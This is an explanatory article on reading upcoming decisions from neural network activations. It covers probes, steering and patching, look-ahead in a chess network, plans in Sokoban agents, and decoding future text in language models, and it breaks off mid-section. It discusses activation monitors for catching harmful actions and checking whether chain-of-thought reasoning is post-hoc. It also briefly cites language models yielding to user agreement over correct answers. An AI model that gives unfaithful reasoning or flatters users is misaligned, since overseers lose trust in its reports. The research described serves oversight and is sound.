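# Reading a language model's upcoming decisions from its internal activations

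## What does it mean to read a decision from a model's activations?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece appears, the network computes internal activations. An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the network computes at a given layer and position in the text. Activations can carry information about things the model has not written yet, such as its answer to a yes-or-no question, the word that will close a rhyme, or whether its reply will be a refusal. Reading a decision from activations means using them to predict that later output. "Decision" here means which of several possible outputs the model goes on to produce. It does not imply that the model deliberates or is aware of anything.

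People want such forecasts for different reasons. An operator who can predict a harmful action can stop it. Others want to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that this text is useful for oversight only if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An answer that was settled before the reasoning started gives reason to doubt that it does. Another reason is more philosophical. Decision theorists argue about agents who face a good predictor of their own choices, and researchers can measure how predictable such an agent is by inspecting a network's internals.

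### From prompt to sampled token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector for each token (its embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for a vector $x$ at one position a layer computes

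$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and information in it persists unless a later layer cancels it. Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives 2,600 residual vectors, or about six million numbers, that a researcher might read information from.

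After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The prompt determines the activations at its last position, but when the program draws tokens at random, the same activations can lead to different text. This limits how well anyone can predict the text from those activations.

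A researcher can take the reading at the end of the prompt (before the model has written anything), partway through the reasoning, or just before the answer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can draw on the whole text so far. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) takes its readings there for this reason. Cox and colleagues read at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain of thought.

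A decision is easiest to read just before the model answers, but that reading is usually the least interesting. The upper layers are already computing the answer's logits by then, so a probe there comes close to reading the output itself. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found such activations in LLaMA-2-13B. When they applied the model's final matrix directly to these activations, the top tokens were words like "true". A forecast is more valuable when more text and computation lie between the reading and the outcome.

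### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a label from activations. The simplest kind to build uses the difference between the average activations for two labels. Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. A researcher gives the model six yes-or-no questions, saves the activation at the last token of each prompt, and then records the model's answer as the label, whether or not it is correct.

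Say the three prompts that led to "yes" gave the activations (3, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 5), and the three that led to "no" gave (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1). The "yes" average is (4, 3) and the "no" average is (1, 1). Subtracting gives the probe direction,

$$w = (4, 3) - (1, 1) = (3, 2),$$

and the score of any activation $(x_1, x_2)$ is $3x_1 + 2x_2$. A natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 2), which comes to 11.5. The "yes" prompts score 13, 19 and 22, the "no" prompts 3, 10 and 2, so the probe gets all six right. That proves little, since these are the cases that built it.

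Real probes do the same in thousands of dimensions. Cox and colleagues averaged across 500 training questions per task, tested on 500 others, and scored each test case by the angle between its activation and $w$. The common alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they separate the training cases as well as possible. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models represent the ranking of their instructions, both methods separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine between their directions was only 0.069 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Many different directions can classify the same cases, so it is risky to speak of *the* direction for a decision.

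### Scoring a probe

Now give the two-number probe five new prompts, sorted here by score:

| Activation | Score | Forecast | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 17 | yes | yes |
| (4, 1) | 14 | yes | yes |
| (2, 3) | 12 | yes | no |
| (3, 1) | 11 | no | yes |
| (2, 1) | 8 | no | no |

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct. The probe got three of five right, or 60%. But three of the five answers were "yes", so always forecasting "yes" without using the activations also scores 60%. The probe is no more accurate than this rule, which is called the majority-class baseline.

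The usual alternative is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The three "yes" cases and two "no" cases in the table make six pairs, and the "yes" case scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The scores do contain information, and a cut-off of 10 would have raised accuracy to 80%.

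The baseline matters most when one outcome is common. Suppose a model complies with 900 of 1,000 requests and refuses 100. A probe that always forecasts compliance is 90% accurate but catches no refusals. A probe that catches 50 of the refusals and raises 50 false alarms is also 90% accurate, but far more useful. Readers can therefore tell little from a probe's accuracy unless they know how common each outcome is.

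AUROC does not depend on that split, which makes it useful but can also make it misleading. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and only 5% of harmless ones. If ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, it will catch nine of them but also raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are real. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work or disruption each warning causes.

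### Changing the activations

A probe only observes. To find out whether the model uses what the probe picks up, researchers change the activations and watch the output.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations during generation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) did this without changing the model's weights. In the two-number example, a prompt with activation (1, 1) scores 5 and leads to "no". Adding $w = (3, 2)$ moves the activation to (4, 3), the average for "yes". If the later layers depend on this direction, the answer should change to "yes".

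However, adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model's output, and a model that then picks at random between two options will change its answer about half the time. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as a vector that is as long as $w$ but perpendicular to it. The vector (2, −3) meets both conditions, and adding it gives (3, −2), which still scores 5. We can attribute the flips to the direction of $w$ only if $w$ flips clearly more answers than such vectors do. Cox and colleagues used random perpendicular vectors of equal length as their control.

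Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark and the later layers used it. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information matters.

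Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can have different results. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, breaking A destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. Patching also misses components that handle whatever the two prompts share. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads will find the components that handle the person, but not those that make the answer a country.

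Both methods treat an activation as a bundle of numbers without asking what is in it. Transcoders try to unpack the bundle. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a much wider substitute to reproduce the MLP's output while keeping few of its units active at once. The training loss is

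$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the substitute's output, $z$ lists how active each unit is, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity counts against it. The units, called features, often have a recognisable meaning. One in the small model GPT-2 responds most to word endings such as "owsky" and "kowski", and so apparently to Polish surnames. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature contribute to all later layers as well, and then traced how features lead to an output. Their substitute chose the same next token as the original small model on only about half of a set of test prompts, so they checked the traced paths by perturbing the original. There is a newer reason for care. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features simply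 match single neurons after all, and that the rest vary more from one training run to the next. A feature with a neat label may partly be a product of the training run that found it.

### Decodable, causally used, general

When a probe scores well, it is easy to confuse three claims, none of which guarantees the next. The first is that the output is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. The second is that the model causally uses the decoded information, meaning that altering it inside the model changes the output as predicted. The third is that the reading is general, meaning that the probe still works on kinds of choice absent from its training data.

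Decodability, meaning that a probe can predict the decision from the activations, is the weakest sense of reading a decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends them only for generating hypotheses. *How Language Models Choose Sides* treats an accurate linear direction as the expected result, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. A probe might also score well by detecting the topic or wording of the question, so probes need control tests.

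Steering can fail to control a behavior even when a probe's score is perfect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two groups made refusals rarer. The paper is a company preprint, and its most detailed tests use one small model. Its probe also learned a fact about the question, whether the thing was real, rather than whether the model would refuse. That makes the failure to control refusals less surprising, but it also shows how easily a perfect score for something close to a decision can be mistaken for a reading of the decision.

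Older experiments by Marks and Tegmark give a cleaner comparison. They built probes for truth from statements about cities, then used the probes' directions to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false translations as true. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages scored 0.77, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success), even though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers.

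A probe can also fail to generalize. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on whether a text was likely, with no reference to truth. These probes did well at judging translations, where likely statements were nearly always true, but did worse than chance on data where likely statements tended to be false. A researcher who had tested only on translations could have concluded that the probe detected truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance on unfamiliar data over performance on familiar data, citing a similar failure in which probes for true statements failed on negated ones.

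Which claim matters depends on what the forecast is for. A monitor that stops harmful actions doesn't need evidence that the model uses the signal being read, because a reliable correlate is enough to raise an alarm. But it has to work on unfamiliar cases, since the most important action to catch may be unlike anything in its training set. Causal evidence matters much more to someone checking whether a model's chain of thought produced its answer. If questions on some topic nearly always get a "yes", a probe that recognises the topic will predict the answer before the reasoning begins, even if the model works out each answer as it writes.

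## Do networks trained on chess, Sokoban and mazes compute future moves before they choose?

Games are well suited to testing whether a network computes later moves before it chooses the present one. In a chess puzzle with a single winning line, a chess program can work out the right move two turns from now, so researchers know what to look for in the activations, whereas in ordinary text nobody can say which later word a model should be preparing. Researchers can then alter what they find and check whether the network still plays the right move now. Some chess networks also choose a move in one pass through their layers, with no search program to try out continuations, so any looking ahead has to happen in the activations.

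### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes in the current board and gives a probability for each legal move. A program using only this network reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

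The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its input positions are the board's 64 squares instead of words, so each square has its own residual stream. A move's score depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves on the squares involved.

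Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's again. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The first-move square is g6 and the third-move square is h4. The experiments test whether activations on h4 affect the network's choice of the knight move.

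Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on hard tactical positions with one forced line, so their results leave open how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. To remove positions that simple rules of thumb can solve, they dropped any puzzle where a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's winning moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, since there is no reason to expect a network that misses the winning line to represent it. The small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the reply is open. These filters favour sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the square the player first moved to in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

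Activation patching required a second board that differed from the first in a way that mattered only to a network that looks ahead. The researchers tried many small changes, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece, and picked one that spoiled Leela's best move but barely affected the small network's output. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square in one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

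In early layers the altered square mattered most, and in late layers the first-move square, where the network reads off its answer. In between, the third-move square stood out. Overwriting it at layer 10 cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches g6, and one attention head, L12H12, appears to carry it there. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight is the one that moves information from the third-move square to the first-move square. Setting this weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, whereas zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

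Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Leela has heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except to the square the rook came from. In 60% of puzzles, interventions of this kind reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

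The researchers built their probe in the form of an attention weight. For each square $y$ it computes a score from the activation there, $h_y$, and the activation at the first-move square, $h_{t_1}$. Leaving out a constant, the probability that $y$ is the third-move square $t_3$ is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^T U^T V h_{t_1}\right),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are matrices learned in training and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe named the right square in 92% of puzzles held back for testing. The board determines the third move, so a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle by itself from any activations that preserve the board. A control with a randomly initialised copy of Leela makes that explanation unlikely, since the same kind of probe reached only 15% there.

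The patching and probe results support each other. The probe can decode the third move, and altering activations on that move's square changes the move Leela plays now. However, Leela starts afresh from the new board each turn rather than storing the third move to play later. The probe forecasts the later move because the filters kept only puzzles in which Leela finds that move again.

### Longer lines and alternatives

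Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth turns. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still above that of a probe on a random network. Overwriting the fifth-move square lowered the odds of the right first move in most groups of five-move puzzles.

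The effect depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and Leela's next move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. L12H12 also had a stronger effect in lines that ended in checkmate. Cruz found signs that L12H12 performs the same function for the third, fourth and fifth moves as for the first three, which looks like a general operation the network can reuse. But a mechanism that works for some capture patterns and not others could also be elaborate pattern matching, and Cruz concedes that the evidence cannot rule this out.

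Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good and led to different third moves. Leela gave each first move a probability of around one half. Overwriting the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. One would expect this if the network compares continuations, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line.

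### When the network does not play the line it computed

A network may not play the right line even when it computes that line and the computation affects its choice of move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layers to activations from earlier in the network. This method, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would play if it skipped the remaining layers. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer's top move was the solution but the final output was a different, worse move. After filtering like that of Jenner and colleagues, 8,648 forgotten puzzles remained, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

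The network still looked ahead in these positions, but its last layers overrode the result. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the third-move square still had an outsized effect, and so did the single attention weight in L12H12. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, zeroing that weight cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

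Leela's late layers seem to drop correct solutions because of a learned bias toward safe play. The dropped solutions involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Late layers also put more weight on moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the effect of steering with random vectors.

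Part of that gain may come from a general push towards aggression rather than from recovering forgotten solutions. Puzzle solutions are unusually aggressive, so any such push should help somewhat. In the broader set, the same steering let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. But it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten solutions, so it helped more where a solution had already appeared.

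Leela's training might also have taught it to prefer the quiet moves in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search program that produces Leela's training targets, and the program put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. More likely, a preference that suits ordinary games carried over to positions where it does harm.

This is a serious problem for forecasting behaviour, because a probe in the middle layers could correctly read the third move of a line that Leela never enters. Probing later layers does not always help, because 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last attention step, with only the final MLP left to run. Forecasting the move would also require knowing how strongly the network favours the alternatives.

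### Sokoban: a plan that persists between moves

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies are called Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs). A DRC has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, whereas Leela chooses a move in a single pass. A DRC also keeps a memory from one action to the next, so unlike Leela, it can retain a plan while carrying it out. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game's rules.

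The memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both probes could also predict "never". The labels came from the agent's later moves, so the probes forecast its actual behaviour even where a better solution existed.

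Such a probe has only 160 weights (32 numbers per square times five possible answers), yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the surrounding squares hardly helped, so the information about a square's future is mainly in that square's own numbers.

Drawing the forecasts as arrows on the board shows the whole plan. The arrows tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first traced a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

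To test whether the agent uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one that also worked. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. If the plan guides behaviour, these edits should make the agent choose the longer route. Edits to the plan for the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and edits to the plan for a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81%. Vectors from untrained probes succeeded in 4% to 34%.

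Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had run a harsher test on a DRC of the same design. They used difficult levels from a standard collection, without making sure that a good alternative existed. For a probe with weights $p$, they made the smallest change to an activation $h$ that would raise its score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

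$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha - p \cdot h}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p \qquad \text{if } p \cdot h < \alpha.$$

They then checked whether the agent acted accordingly. For the direction probes, the table's best case counts an edit as successful if at least one alternative direction worked. The prediction score is F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects.

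| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe, and both were far better at predicting the network's behavior than at controlling it. No one could have told from the prediction scores alone that edits to the box directions would work much more often than the other edits.

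Differences between the experiments could explain why the figure for the agent's direction was low even though Bush and colleagues succeeded. Bush and colleagues edited many squares, repeated the edits at every step and made sure the other route worked. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so activations elsewhere still held the old plan. The new direction would often have ruined the level. When they stopped pushing the network towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

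In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later inspected each of the network's 96 channels and found that 59 directly represent paths. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across all squares. High activity in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right, so the plan can be read without a trained probe. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others for much later, which lets the network keep two plans when two boxes will cross the same square at different times.

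Erasing what these 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share of levels solved by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this work that the representation found by the earlier probes was predictive rather than causal, because the probes also weighted channels that merely correlated with the plan. Their figures support this better for the agent than for boxes. In the best-case test, editing the agent channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the old probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. The 53.2% figure may understate the role of the agent channels, since they affect the next action only when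 the agent is not pushing a box.

Because the channels have plain meanings, the researchers could also trace how the network builds a plan. When a target lies a few empty squares to the right of a box, the input layers first activate the "push right" channel next to both the box and the target. Other weights then extend this activity square by square, rightwards from the box and leftwards from the target, until the two parts meet. A wall in the way produces negative activity, which the same weights spread back along the route until the route disappears. If two routes leave the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

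The 2024 paper reported, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans before choosing one. The later work shows two routes active at the same time before one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. Making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large also allowed the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level.

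### What extra computation does to the plan

A plan built step by step should improve if the network has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the probes' forecasts of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

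The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. The main benefit was fewer early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box to a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The agent also gains time without help. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Training evidently rewarded this delay when the plan was not ready, even though every step carries a small penalty. At the start of such a circle, the plan was worse than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 of 51% against 68%), and it then improved faster. Giving the agent six free steps at the beginning removed about 75% of the early circles.

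The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends heavily on when the activations are read. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each level, when the network is still forming its plan. After that, their probe correctly forecast at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Forecasts from the first few activations would have been much less accurate.

### Mazes: reading a destination

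An older study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined where an agent was heading rather than its sequence of moves. The agent was a network that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

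The first forecast of the maze agent's choice used no activations. It used three distances, such as how far the cheese lay from the square where the two routes parted, and predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would was right 71.4% of the time. A probe on this network would need to exceed 82.4% to show that the activations add anything to a simple description of the maze.

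At a layer about halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of the 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from another maze changed the agent's most likely action where the routes split in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The gap shows that the network uses the recorded position, while the 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information. The replacement did not necessarily fail in the other 60% of cases, because two positions of the cheese can call for the same turn.

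Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Changing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also encode its location.

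These channels encode a possible destination rather than a plan. They mark where the cheese is, but the agent may go to the corner instead. The experiments also do not reveal a stored route like the arrows in Sokoban. Forecasting the agent's path would require knowing which of the two goals the agent will pursue and how the network turns a goal into steps.

### What carries over to language models

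Leela shows that a transformer can learn to compute later moves and use them, although nobody designed it to. Jenner and colleagues caution that this does not immediately support conclusions about language models. Looking ahead may be unusually useful in chess, and they chose positions where it helps most.

The methods carry over to language models more easily than the results, but the finding that late layers can override a computed solution has a parallel there. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user changed the output.

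Games are much easier to study than language models because each square on the board has its own activations. Researchers looking for a future rook move to h4 can start with the activations for h4. A future word has no position of its own until the model reaches it, so anything the model computes about that word beforehand must be at earlier positions, mixed with other information. Researchers have to search for it across layers and tokens, and each extra place they search raises the chance of finding a pattern by accident.

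Text also rarely has a single best continuation. In a forced chess line, a program can label the third move and check whether an edit made the first move worse. A language model can express the same idea in many ways, and random sampling may produce a different one each time. If an edit changes a word, the new word may be another reasonable choice. Researchers who want a test as clear as a chess puzzle therefore look for places where few words fit, such as the end of a rhyming line.

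## How much of the coming text can be decoded from a language model's activations?

Even in ordinary text, researchers have used a model's activations to decode single words a few tokens ahead, the topic of the next paragraph, and rough properties of a whole reply, such as its length. It is harder to say why the activations contain this information, since they could include clues about later text without the model preparing for it.

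### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much a single activation reveals about the tokens after the next one. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model's next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the question is whether the activation at "in" also carries information about "York".

The simplest method used a linear map to predict a later token from the activation. In another, a form of activation patching, Pal and colleagues copied the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and let the model continue. If the model then writes "New York City", the information must have come from the copied activation. This worked best when they replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with ten vectors they had trained to draw out the information.

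With the trained vectors, the predictions matched the model's own later tokens more than 48% of the time at the best layers, in the middle of the network. A baseline based only on how often one token follows another reached 20.1%.

The 48% figure probably overstates what one activation reveals in ordinary text. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token of the real text correctly, which favours predictable passages. The patching method also supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" as input when it predicted "York". Accuracy depended heavily on the model's confidence in its next token. Accuracy for the token after that was 26% when this confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. A user could measure this confidence before making a forecast and keep only the reliable forecasts.

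### Properties of a whole reply

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They trained probes on activations from the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the reply. The two structural properties were the number of tokens and the number of steps in a maths solution. The two content properties were which of four animals the model would introduce into a story and which multiple-choice option it would choose after explaining its reasoning. The last two were whether the model would answer a hard question correctly and whether it would take the right side on a factual claim.

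The main tests used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their base models. The models always output the most probable token, so each prompt had only one reply to predict. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer rather than linear classifiers.

The probes' forecasts of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the chat models, and less strongly in the base models. The probes for the other four properties did clearly better than chance in both kinds of model. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, such as a different set of maths problems, it was less accurate but still beat chance. Within a model family, probes were more accurate on larger models. The probes also predicted a reply's length far better than the models did when asked to estimate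 it.

These forecasts differ in how far ahead they reach. Replies could run to 1,000 tokens, so a forecast of length can concern an endpoint that is far away. But the story task required only a single sentence, and the multiple-choice task required one short sentence of explanation before the answer, so the animal or the chosen option was often only a few words away.

Dong and colleagues also added examples cut off a few tokens before the animal, the chosen option or the end of the reply, and split these and the original examples between the training and test sets. The main scores may therefore mix predictions made from the prompt with easier ones made just before the outcome.

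When they applied the probes at successive points in a reply, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a plan that fades while the model attends to local wording and then becomes clear again. But the choice of training positions may also help explain the pattern, because a probe trained on activations from the end of the prompt and from just before the key word should do best in those two places, even if the information never fades.

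### The next paragraph

A probe trained on one property detects only that property. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) instead tried to turn activations into a readable version of the next paragraph. They used activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line between paragraphs, before the model had written any of the new one.

Pochinkov and colleagues' first method copies the activations at the blank line into a fresh run of the same model with no other text, and the model then generates text from them. Their second method uses a linear map, trained on the model's own writing, to convert the activations into a vector that summarises the next paragraph. A separate network then turns this vector into text. For comparison, they also had the model write with no context, with the first few tokens of the real paragraph, or with the full preceding text.

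| How the text was produced | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First 5 tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Activations copied into a fresh run | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to a summary vector | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Another language model judged subject and detail. The similarity score is the cosine between vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts. By this score, decoding from the activations works about as well as seeing the first five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map usually recovers the general subject but few specifics. Copying the activations often misses the subject altogether but can recover more detail when it works.

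A score of 76% for a related subject is less impressive than the 4% baseline suggests. Successive paragraphs of an article usually share a subject, so an activation that encoded only the article's topic would also score well. The baseline run has no context, so it lacks the topic too. A fairer baseline would guess the next paragraph from the topic of the previous one.

Another experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues comes closer to separating information about the coming text from the topic of the text so far. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and copied the activations at each token around the break between them. Text generated from activations before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. This rose to 0.48 for activations at the break. The activations there contain information about what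 comes next, although the prompt had already named both topics.

They take the sudden rise as a sign that the model looks ahead very little before the break, but the method can't show this reliably. A model that continues from the middle of a paragraph will normally finish that paragraph first, so its output may not reflect information about the next one even if the activation contains it.

They also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the real outline's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%. A 3-billion-parameter model may have no detailed outline at that point, or it may store one in a form that a linear map cannot read.

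### Different tasks, different horizons

How far ahead text can be decoded from activations also depends on what the model has learned to write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on two artificial tasks. One was to continue strings that followed an invented grammar. The other was to write a path from point 1 to point 2, given a shuffled list of links between numbered points.

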